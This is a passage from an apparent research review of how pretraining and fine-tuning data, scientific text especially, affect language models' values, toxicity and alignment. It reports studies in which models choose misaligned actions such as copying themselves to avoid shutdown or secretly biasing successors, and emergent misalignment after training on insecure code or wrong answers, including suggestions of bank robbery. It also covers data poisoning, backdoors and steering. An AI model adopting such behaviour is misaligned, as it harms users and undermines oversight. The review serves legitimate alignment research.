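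The failure may have more to do with memory than with honesty. The prompt ended where a reference had to begin, so the model had no easy way to leave it blank. When Taylor and colleagues represented papers by code numbers instead of titles, the model invented only 3.5 per cent of the rarest references, but almost all the rest of those were wrong. A test called Known Unknowns let models respond that an answer was unknown. The largest Galactica model got 41.3 per cent right and OPT got 52.2 per cent, while guessing would have given about 50 per cent. The test has fewer than 50 questions, so the difference between the models could be due to chance.

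### What Galactica knew about morality

Taylor and colleagues tested moral knowledge only as part of two large collections of tasks. Moral Disputes has multiple-choice questions about arguments in applied ethics, such as what a philosopher has claimed about punishment. In Moral Scenarios, each question describes two short scenes, and the model has to choose which, if either, involves a clear moral wrong. Moral Permissibility presents dilemmas and compares the model's yes-or-no answers with those most people give. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest Galactica model, OPT, BLOOM and Chinchilla, a general-purpose model from DeepMind.

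| Test | Galactica | OPT | BLOOM | Chinchilla | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Disputes | 56.6 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 77.5 | 25 |
| Business Ethics | 48.0 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 72.0 | 25 |
| Moral Scenarios | 24.2 | 25.4 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 25 |
| Moral Permissibility | 49.7 | 54.4 | 57.0 | not reported | 50 |

Galactica beat OPT by a wide margin on Moral Disputes, but OPT seems to have had trouble with the multiple-choice format. It got 6.7 per cent of the European history questions right and none of the jurisprudence questions, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Galactica's pretraining had included multiple-choice questions. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of these questions from those of the scientific corpus.

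The comparison with Chinchilla is more informative, since Chinchilla could clearly handle the format. Galactica was 21 points behind on Moral Disputes and 24 behind on Business Ethics, but only 5 behind on virology and level on mathematics. Galactica's developers had removed many philosophy and business papers from its corpus, which fits this pattern. But Chinchilla was also 16 points ahead on clinical knowledge, which a model should learn well from a medical corpus. Part of Chinchilla's advantage probably came from training on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Galactica's 450 billion.

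Galactica did no better than chance on Moral Scenarios, and neither did OPT or BLOOM. The test is hard because each question requires two correct judgements. A model that judged each scene correctly 60 per cent of the time would get only about 36 per cent of the questions right, which is close to Chinchilla's score. Galactica's result therefore does not show that scientific text in particular lacks moral knowledge.

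The Moral Permissibility task gives slightly better evidence of a gap. Galactica scored below both OPT and BLOOM on it, although it beat them on average across 57 varied tasks from the same collection (48.7 per cent, against 43.4 for OPT and 42.6 for BLOOM). It also did worse than both on English proverbs. A model trained mainly on papers might well learn less about the moral judgements of ordinary people than about arguments in ethics. But Moral Permissibility has only about 340 questions, and none of the three models scored far above chance on it.

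### A moral direction inside a model

Exams can miss knowledge that a model has but cannot express in the required format. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for moral knowledge in the internal representations of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They took verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", put them into questions such as "Should I lie?", and used BERT to convert each question into a long list of numbers. They then calculated the direction in which these lists varied most. Actions that people condemn lay towards one end and actions that people approve of towards the other. If u is the list for a new phrase and m is the direction, the phrase's moral score is

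score = u · m,

which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. Schramowski and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, with "kill people" at −1.

The direction accounted for only about a quarter of the variation among the questions, but the scores correlated strongly with people's judgements in two studies, one of students and one of online workers. Some scores were cruder than people's judgements. For example, BERT gave "having a gun" a low score in every context, including self-defence, where people were divided.

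Schramowski and colleagues also used the scores to steer another model, GPT-2, away from toxic text. This shows that researchers can use one model's moral knowledge to influence another model's output. It does not show that BERT held any values, and Schramowski and colleagues say they did not aim to show that such models understand morality.

BERT was trained mainly on books, many of them fiction, and Wikipedia. Scientific papers would give a model less material for learning such a direction. If researchers applied the same method to Galactica, they might find a weaker direction, or one that mainly separated careful experiments from careless ones.

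### Textbooks written by a machine

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its training data contained 30 billion tokens, about 6 billion of them real code. Other language models wrote the rest, mostly in the style of textbooks. The text covered 20,000 topics, including science, everyday activities and theory of mind (the understanding that other people have thoughts and feelings of their own). Like Galactica, phi-1.5 had no post-training.

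Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts designed to draw out toxic or biased text and graded the responses by hand. They report that phi-1.5 passed 47, failed 34 and did not understand 4, although these add up to only 85. They also tested two general models about five times its size. Llama2-7B failed 54 prompts and did not understand 13, while Falcon-7B failed 50 and did not understand 17. Each passed fewer than 20. Phi-1.5 passed 58 per cent of the prompts it understood and the other two passed just over a quarter of theirs, so its better results did not come from misunderstanding the prompts.

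One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the first thing the model would do if it were an AI that had just become self-aware after years of taking orders from people. Falcon-7B wrote that it would try to kill them all. Llama2-7B wrote that it would try to work out what it was. Phi-1.5 wrote about trying to understand the motives behind people's orders, followed by a lecture on theory of mind. Its continuation included a story in which the AI hurt someone by obeying an apparently harmless order, and concluded that an AI should learn to empathise. Apart from the self-aware AI, much of the continuation could have come from a psychology textbook.

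This is the most encouraging result so far for the hope that factual text will produce good conduct, but the source of the apparent concern for people is unclear. If the models that wrote the textbooks had been through post-training, their considerate manner could have carried over into the text. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that models can pass on traits even through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Textbooks written by people might therefore have a different effect.

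Li and colleagues also trained a model of the same size and design as phi-1.5 on filtered web text alone. Comparing the two on the 86 prompts would have isolated the effect of the training text much better, but they reported results only for phi-1.5, Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B. Even that comparison would have been between web pages and machine-written textbooks, so it could not have shown what happens when a model learns from real papers.

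### Models trained on code and chemistry

Source code contains even less moral advice than papers do. StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, was trained mostly on code, along with programmers' notes and discussions of bugs. *StarCoder* (2023) compares it with LLaMA-13B, a general model, and CodeGen, another code model. StarCoderBase had the lowest stereotype score on StereoSet, at 55.5, compared with 61.3 for CodeGen and 63.4 for LLaMA. But CodeGen did better than StarCoderBase on CrowS-Pairs, with 59.1 against 61.9.

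CodeGen also did better on toxicity. Out of 10,000 continuations, a classifier flagged about 21 from CodeGen, 42 from StarCoderBase and 74 from LLaMA. CodeGen's developers had trained it on general text before code, so these results do not support a simple rule that less general text makes a model less toxic. The rates were also low, below one per cent for all three models.

The developers then gave StarCoder a long prompt containing sample conversations with a polite, honest and "emotionally aware" technical assistant. The model could play this part fairly well without any post-training, but *StarCoder* reports that the model sometimes made offensive comments, though not how often. So even a model trained mainly on code could adopt an assistant's persona, but prompting it with examples of a polite assistant did not ensure that it was always polite.

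A security test gives some evidence of how a model behaves outside conversation. StarCoderBase had to complete programs in situations where programmers often introduce known weaknesses. Of the 855 valid programs it produced, 340 (about 40 per cent) contained the weakness. Insecure code can harm the people who use it, but the model probably produced it because it was trained to predict what programmers usually write. A model trained on papers could similarly learn common but questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analysis that worked.

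Toxicity tests also miss some ways code can reflect prejudice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's Codex model could be led to write racist comments in code, and that the structure of its programs could reflect stereotypes about gender, race and class. For instance, a registration form that gives everyone a spouse of the opposite sex would contain no insult for a classifier to detect. Codex was GPT-3 with further training on code, so its prejudices may have come from the web text used to train GPT-3.

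Developers have sometimes assumed, without testing it, that specialised text makes a model safer. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) repeats the claim, based on results for the first StarCoder, that code models produce less harmful content than web models. However, its own tests covered only code models, most of which had similar scores.

The evidence from chemistry is weaker still. Acharya and colleagues trained models from scratch on 53 million scientific abstracts, with a focus on chemistry. Their ethics statement says that they saw no biased or toxic behaviour from any model during their experiments. But those experiments consisted mainly of identifying the names of chemicals, writing molecular formulas, estimating molecular weights and answering multiple-choice questions, which gave the models little opportunity to produce biased or toxic text. The statement also covers the general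 models used for comparison, so it doesn't show whether training on scientific text made a difference. The researchers tested the models on the Moral Disputes and Moral Scenarios exams, but reported the results only as part of an average over thirteen humanities subjects.

### Politeness without good values

The formal style of scientific writing could explain most of Galactica's low toxicity, since journals rarely print insults. Given an abusive prompt, a model trained on papers might continue as though quoting an interview or describing a dataset. It could do this without any tendency to treat people well.

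Formal language can also carry serious prejudice. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. The researchers prompted two of them with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote in the style of a demographic study and made up the statistics, including a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, one of 82,000 for the whole province. The second text could do more harm because it looks like evidence, but a classifier that looks for abusive language might well miss it.

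This is a single example from each model, and the prompt had already named the subject. The larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group when it was given a neutral opening in the style of a news report. The corpus was also historical rather than scientific. But the example shows why a low toxicity score would not be reassuring in a model that had learned from Morton's work on skulls.

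Other researchers have trained larger models on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several with different cut-off dates. The largest is talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. Its training data contained 260 billion tokens of pre-1930 English, more than twice as many tokens as Galactica's. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people had to predict this model's stated moral verdicts on twelve situations, such as whether it would call something good, bad or neither. The researchers scored the predictions against one reference answer for each situation. They did not study the model's conduct.

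*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, cautions that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. The same caution applies to scientific writing. A researcher might worry for a week about her rats' distress, then write a methods section that gives only the dose and the time of death. A model could learn to imitate her paper perfectly without learning anything about her concern.

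Low stereotype scores need a separate explanation, because CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, not how polite its output is. A model seems about as likely to score low because it hasn't learned some stereotypes as because it tends to treat groups equally. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model can match groups with the traits people associate with them. If it can do this accurately but still shows no preference for stereotyped sentences, a lack of knowledge would not explain its score.

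Even that would be far from showing that the model held a value. The moral exams measure only knowledge. The toxicity tests provide some evidence of consistency, since Galactica's continuations remained comparatively mild after abusive openings. But neither Galactica nor phi-1.5 had to give anything up to complete a sentence politely, as a model does when it takes a detour in HarvestBench.

The effect of further training is also unknown. Acharya and colleagues trained some of their chemistry models to follow instructions, but measured only how well those models did chemistry. Taylor and colleagues suggested similar training for Galactica as future work.

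## Experiments that change what a model reads during pretraining

Galactica and Chinchilla differed in more than their training text, so nobody can tell which differences in their results came from the text. To find out, researchers have to pretrain the same model several times and change only the text. Tice and colleagues did this at an estimated cost of about $35,000 per model.

### What the text says about AI

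Tice and colleagues put four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model through the same stages of training. The unfiltered version read ordinary web text, including text about AI. For the filtered version, they used word lists to find documents about AI or hostile machines such as HAL 9000, and replaced these documents, 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, with others from the same collection. The other two versions read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which added about one per cent to the total. One version's documents described AIs choosing badly, while the other's described AIs choosing well, often after considering the bad option.

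The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or secretly to the AI's own values. The misaligned action always gives the AI something useful for many goals, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article-based questions but not those in the textbook-based questions. There were about 2,800 documents per article-based question in each direction. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the prompt told the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

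| Training text | Base model, article questions (%) | Base model, textbook questions (%) | After post-training, article questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Talk of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Tice and colleagues attribute these results to out-of-context learning. Suppose thousands of documents describe an AI that could copy itself to another server to avoid being shut down, but decides not to. To predict these documents, the model has to learn that AIs in this position usually decline to copy themselves. When a prompt later begins "You are an artificial intelligence", the model predicts what such a character would do, and so behaves as the documents describe even though the prompt doesn't mention them.

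On the textbook questions, which described situations that no synthetic document covered, the aligned examples cut misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent, while the misaligned examples had no effect. The drop shows that the models did not merely memorise answers, but they may still have learned something shallow, such as a rule to pick whichever action defers to the developers.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested the mechanism more directly. They generated two sets of 5,400 documents in favour of animal welfare. One set was based on the claim that ordinary training as an AI assistant leads a system to care about other creatures as well as people, and the other did not mention AI. The model trained on the first set gave noticeably more compassionate answers. Out-of-context learning would predict this, because that model's documents described AI assistants and it was going to answer as one.

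Post-training reduced the differences between Tice and colleagues' models but did not remove them. It moved the model trained on extra misaligned examples from worst to second best, choosing the misaligned action 21 per cent of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily if examples of it appear early in training. When they added such documents only in midtraining or at the very end, the post-trained models still chose the misaligned action 42 or 43 per cent of the time.

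These were small models answering two-option questions, and a model can pick the right answer without being able or inclined to act accordingly. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. They also found that post-training removed most of the effect on questionnaires about traits such as narcissism. Alignment documents are evidently not the only way to get a low misalignment score, since OLMo-2, an ordinary open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time with the same prompt.

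The most important limit for the question of a mostly factual corpus is that the filtered web text lacked most writing about AI but still contained everything else, including novels, family quarrels and advice columns. The experiment therefore shows how descriptions of AI affect a model playing an AI, but not what happens when most of the other moral content is missing.

The filtered model's score gives a hint about that other content. Each question had two options and appeared in both orders, so a model with no preference would have chosen the misaligned action about half the time. The filtered model chose it only 31 and 22 per cent of the time, although it had read very little about how AIs behave. It may have applied what it had learned about human honesty and loyalty to an AI, or it may have noticed that the misaligned options were full of words like "secretly". A science corpus would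 contain fewer of whatever human examples the model drew on.

### Whether a cleaner corpus helps

Removing talk of AI made the models better behaved. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving out abusive language helps too. They trained models with one billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for its abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. They trained each version twice.

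As expected, adding more 4chan data made the base models more toxic, at least up to 20 per cent. The model trained with 10 per cent 4chan data had an average toxicity score of 49.5 out of 100 on one set of prompts, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. But when the researchers tried to reduce toxicity in both models, the 4chan model ended up less toxic than the clean one. One method was to find the directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to toxicity and push the activity the other way. A weak push lowered the score to 16.3 for the 4chan model, but only to 36.3 for the clean model. Training on pairs of preferred and less preferred answers lowered the scores to 27.5 for the 4chan model and 38.9 for the clean one. Training on good examples alone left a much smaller gap, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

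The explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. It usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of feature i by its largest overlap with any other feature j,

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|,

where each v is a direction of length one. If toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with medical vocabulary, pushing a model ten units away from toxicity would also push it eight units away from medicine. In a tiny model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger model, simple classifiers could detect toxicity in the internal activity slightly more accurately if the model had read 4chan.

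When 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the pretraining data, steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the clean one. The strongest steering lowered the toxicity score of the model trained on 4chan to 2.6, but it also worsened that model's prediction of ordinary text more than it worsened the clean model's.

This result is consistent with the filtering result. Li and colleagues found that training on clean text produced a better base model, but a worse one after correction. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the filtered model remained better than the unfiltered one after post-training, but the model trained on the most bad examples overtook both. The comparison is loose because one team measured the tone of sentences and the other measured choices about power and deception. Still, both results suggest that a model must be exposed to some bad conduct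 before post-training can make it avoid that conduct reliably.

A third experiment found that filtering out harmful text had little effect on a model's values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept one of their models from learning to predict harmful documents, which made up 5.5 per cent of the tokens. In moral dilemmas, the model ranked values much as the unfiltered model did, with learning and creativity at the top.

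### Text written to teach a value

Brazilek and Tidmarsh used documents that looked rather like part of a factual corpus. These documents were written as institutional reports and policy papers, and contained claims that attention to animal welfare gives better results, but no instructions to care about animals. Appeals to the authority of trusted institutions were especially effective.

The earlier comparison of the two training formats, in which documents scored 77 per cent and questions with answers 40, overstates the documents' advantage, because they contained about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.2 million. The test also had only 26 questions, and another language model graded the responses. A better control used documents on urban density, produced in the same way. The model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7 per cent, compared with 44.8 per cent for the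 model trained on the urban density documents. The animal documents also increased compassion towards people, although they never mentioned people, and this effect persisted through further training on unrelated instructions.

It is less clear whether the concern for animals itself survives later training. The paper claims in its list of contributions that the effect survives ordinary fine-tuning, but reports in its abstract that the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples. The scores support the abstract. After 2,500 unrelated examples, the document-trained model still led by 47.9 to 41.7 per cent, but after 5,000 the gap was half a point and no longer significant. The model trained on questions and answers had meanwhile gained about 11 points, even though the extra examples had nothing to do with animals. The two models may therefore have ended up with similar scores partly because both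 had learned the same style of answer.

Minder and colleagues tested the effect of giving a model a character to imitate throughout pretraining. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles the assistant should follow, and had another model comment on about a tenth of the training documents in light of it. Each comment was a short first-person reflection, on average 53 tokens long, and together they added only 0.55 per cent to the text. One version of the model was trained on these comments from the start of pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third not at all. All three then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant showed that character.

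In the tests, models had to choose between two actions in dilemmas that their training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers that researchers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. Among models with three billion parameters, those that read the comments from the start made risky choices 18 percentage points less often than those that read no comments, and 19 points less often than those that read them only in midtraining. Models that read the comments from the start also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values. In smaller models with less training, the two differences in risky choices were only about 2 and 4 points.

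Further tests suggest that these models had learned more than a set of phrases. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had read the comments from the start still cited that article about a fifth as often as it would have with those examples, whereas the model without comments never cited it. When the researchers disabled the models' ability to refuse harmful requests, the models with early comments kept their lead on the dilemmas.

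But the lead in the dilemmas largely vanished when post-training used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead of answers written in the same character. A model can therefore learn a character's values in pretraining and not use them, because post-training has given the assistant a different character. Minder and colleagues also measured choices by the probability the model gave to each option, since small models often avoid the question when they answer freely, so the results are weak evidence of what the models would do in a real laboratory.

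In one of their smaller experiments, they replaced the first-person comments with third-person comments or with summaries of the document, and the model followed the constitution hardly better than one that had read no comments. This matters for scientific text because scientists who write "we" in a paper are mostly reporting what they did, not what they think is right.

Minder and colleagues also came close to testing the effect of science text itself when they trained their finished models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Every model then did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, though the ones with early comments kept their lead. The share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples reversed most of the losses. The experiment does not show that chemistry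 teaches bad values, because any narrow training can make a model forget earlier lessons and the researchers did not try another subject for comparison. The models had also partly forgotten how to answer with a single letter.

Model spec midtraining follows a similar plan at a later stage, using the specification that describes how a model should behave. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) list it with synthetic persona pretraining as an attempt to shape a model's tendencies before post-training. Such methods depend on someone writing the desired values into the text, so they are evidence that text can transmit values, but not that papers written for other purposes will do so.

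### Biases that reach the reward model

Pretraining can also influence post-training. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers in place of human judges, and they usually build it by training an existing language model on people's preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

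An earlier study found that one reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and one based on Llama to forms of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preferences. Christian and colleagues found that this was a general pattern. Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement and ability higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

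To see whether the bias came from the underlying language models, they compared the probabilities these models gave to each word. If p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama, the score is

½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p).

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 10 per cent and Llama 40 per cent, the score is 0.35. If the probabilities are one and four in a million, the ratio is the same but the score is almost zero, because either model would almost never produce the word. Among more than 85,000 vocabulary entries, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. These scores came from instruction-trained models, but the base models showed the same contrast between words about achievement and words about relationships.

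Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the same preferences. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. Bringing the two close together took about 100,000 pairs of answers, which still did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. So preference training can weaken a bias from pretraining, but it may need a lot of data.

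The study cannot show which texts caused the bias, because Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as data. A model that ranks "Freedom" first also might not choose freedom when that means giving up something else. But a reward model's scores influence what the assistant learns, so even a slight bias could affect the assistant's behavior if post-training reinforces it many times.

### The first token or the last stage

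In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that values should be part of training from the beginning. In their view, users can easily get round a model's values because present methods teach it to be capable first and then add values superficially. They propose rewriting the training text as the experience of a single narrator. For example, the model would read a text in which someone says that they are reading *Moby Dick* today, rather than the novel alone. A lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Simple ideas about honesty would come before hard cases in medicine or law.

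The paper by Aydin and colleagues is a proposal without experiments, and its comparison with bringing up a child assumes that a model learns values in a similar way. They admit that nobody knows how to state a set of values precisely, but hope that well-chosen text could convey them without a formal statement. They also admit that companies may prefer a neutral base model that they can adapt to many products, but reply that a model trained on a mixture of everyone's opinions isn't neutral. This is a serious objection for a mostly factual corpus, since developers might choose such a corpus because they think it neutral.

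Minder and colleagues' results are the best evidence for starting early, but the best evidence that this may be unnecessary comes from Tice and colleagues. After post-training, their model that had read aligned examples throughout chose the misaligned action 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.4 per cent for one that read them only in the final one billion tokens and saw about a tenth as much synthetic text. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' late documents described nearly the same kind of choice as the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues' models had to apply general principles to new dilemmas. Minder and colleagues also found that midtraining was enough to make models resist attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers.

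Leaving values to post-training has practical advantages. Developers can fix a mistake much more cheaply by repeating a short final stage than by repeating all of pretraining, and people who disagree about values can start from the same base model. Some evidence also suggests that particular habits form late. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces how models learn to give way under pressure from a user, and tries to predict from earlier checkpoints which questions the released model will give way on. During pretraining, a checkpoint's answers without pressure explained up to 45 per cent of the variation, and information about where the checkpoint itself gave way added at most 14 percentage points. That information became more useful only in post-training. The study covers one bad habit, so it does not show that honesty or compassion develops in the same way.

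Castillo and colleagues offer a compromise, which is to build in a means of control during pretraining and choose the values later. An ordinary model has to guess from the context what kind of text it is reading. If f stands for the kind of text, then

P(next word | context) = Σ P(next word | context, f) × P(f | context),

where the sum runs over the possible kinds. Suppose an insult comes next 0.1 per cent of the time on Wikipedia and 5 per cent of the time on Reddit. If the context has a 10 per cent chance of coming from Reddit, the model should expect an insult with a probability of about 0.6 per cent. A few rude sentences might raise the chance of Reddit to 90 per cent and the probability of an insult to 4.5 per cent. If the developer could fix f as Wikipedia, the probability would stay at 0.1 per cent whatever the user wrote.

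In their three-billion-parameter model, f is a list of features, chosen from 844, that the next passage should or should not have. A separate part of the network processes this list, and the text cannot alter it. Castillo and colleagues report that they could steer this model more strongly than comparable open models, and that it resisted prompts designed to undo the steering. They trained it on web pages selected for educational content, so the method does not seem to need a full range of ordinary writing. But the method can make a model follow a value only if the training text contains enough examples of the relevant feature. The experiment also measures how well someone else can control the model, not whether the model has an ethical disposition of its own.

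### Extrapolating to a corpus of science

All these experiments started from web text and changed a small part of it, so applying their results to a corpus of only scientific texts is extrapolation. Technical papers on deception and power-seeking in AI systems could make up a larger share of that corpus than they do of the web, unless the developers removed them. These papers describe AI systems failing more often than behaving well. A base model trained on them might therefore make misaligned choices about as often as Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model, or more often if it also lacked the human examples that may have helped their filtered model.

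Developers could probably change this by adding a small share of documents about AIs behaving well. One per cent of a corpus the size of Galactica's would be about a billion tokens. The documents could be case studies or technical reports, so they would still look factual. But the experiment would no longer show what a model learns from scientific texts alone, because the developers would have added the values on purpose.

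Values unrelated to AI would probably have a weaker effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's reports show that dry institutional prose can make a model's answers more compassionate, but their documents discussed animal welfare repeatedly, whereas a typical paper on rats covers it in one standard sentence. Minder and colleagues' failure with third-person comments is also evidence against a strong effect. A model trained on journals would probably know the rules on animal experiments well but show only a slight tendency to apply them elsewhere.

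Galactica's scores suggest that a model trained only on scientific texts would rarely be abusive at first. But if Li and colleagues' finding extends to other kinds of bad conduct, the model might have an indistinct concept of cruelty or manipulation, which would make these harder to remove in post-training without side effects. Papers that analyse abuse might teach the model the concept in place of abusive text, but nobody has tested that.

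Post-training might also fail to draw on the character the model knew best, the researcher. Ordinary conversation data would not match that character, so the assistant might not adopt even its honesty about evidence. Journals use words like "accuracy" far more often than "friendship", and a reward model built on the same base might score answers with a similar bias until it had been trained on a great many human preferences.

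## Experiments in which technical or factual data changes a model's conduct

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents taught concern for animals by discussing it repeatedly. A mostly factual corpus would consist largely of code, measurements and technical explanations that never mention values. Since 2025, several teams have found that such text can also change how a model treats others. They fine-tuned finished assistants, training them a little further on a small set of examples, and the models' conduct changed in situations that had little to do with those examples.

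### Insecure code and wrong answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered by accident that training a model to write insecure code can also make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model specialised in code. It did not appear when Betley's team used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational material.

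The educational control is the more revealing of the two because it shows that what a flaw implies about a programmer depends on the request. A programmer is being helpful if a lecturer asks for an insecure login page to show a class, but careless or dishonest if a shopkeeper asks for a login page and gets the same code without a warning. Although the code states no values, a reader can infer something about the programmer from the shopkeeper's version.

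*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, then tested wrong answers in place of insecure code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. It gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 prompts on other subjects. They counted a response as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a factual mistake alone did not count.

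Copies of the model trained on wrong answers became misaligned to a similar degree in all eight fields, including mathematics and science, while copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. When a user asked the copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, possibly in part because the obviously wrong ones led to more absurd replies, which the grader classed as incoherent.

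The effect can be large. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of its answers remained coherent. Data that are only partly wrong can also cause misalignment. In datasets of 6,000 examples, some misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong, although for code it took 75 per cent.

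Correct answers in science and mathematics therefore did no harm, but the experiment had little chance of showing a benefit, because GPT-4o had already been through post-training and presumably gave few malicious answers to begin with. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned after only five to ten steps of training on harmless, ordinary text written by people, although it also became slightly incoherent.

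### From the facts to the kind of author

Accurate data can also have this kind of effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated bird names, and the models took on a nineteenth-century persona. The old names aren't false, and they contain no opinion except about what to call the birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team built six datasets of this kind, including one made from city names. Their effects included personas from other eras and a political slant towards Israel.

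One explanation is that the model learns from the choice of facts what kind of author would have chosen them. Bayes' theorem shows how little evidence this might take. Suppose that nineteenth-century writers use the old name for a bird 90 per cent of the time, and modern writers, who occasionally quote old books, 10 per cent of the time. Each old name then makes a nineteenth-century author nine times as likely relative to a modern one, so that after n names

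odds of a nineteenth-century author = initial odds × 9ⁿ.

If the initial odds were 1 to 10,000, five names would raise them to about 6 to 1 in favour. A model that had settled on such an author would probably also recommend a railway when asked about transport, as that author would.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the examples more probable, without explicitly doing this calculation. One way to make them more probable is to strengthen a character the model has already learned. But the examples would fit equally well with a modern author who prefers old names for birds, and a model that learned only this habit would discuss transport normally. For the broader change to be more likely, the model must have learned the character of a nineteenth-century naturalist better than that of a modern eccentric. The result therefore depends on the pretraining data as well as on the bird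 names.

The same reasoning applies to insecure code and wrong advice. A helpful expert would rarely give a dangerous answer without comment, whereas a malicious character would do so often and would also suggest crimes such as bank robbery. Soligo and others have argued that it is easier to make a model misaligned in general than to make it misbehave on only one task, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

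Wang and colleagues found some evidence for it inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, to compare 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 whose activity had risen, then strengthened and weakened each one to test its effect on the model's behaviour. Strengthening the most influential feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Most of the other nine leading features related to sarcasm or fiction.

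Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding inaccurate answers, without showing it any examples. It also became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A reward carries very little information, so the model probably already had some representation of such a character.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. They think misalignment spreads to whatever resembles the training data, as the model itself represents it. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance

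1 − cos(x, c),

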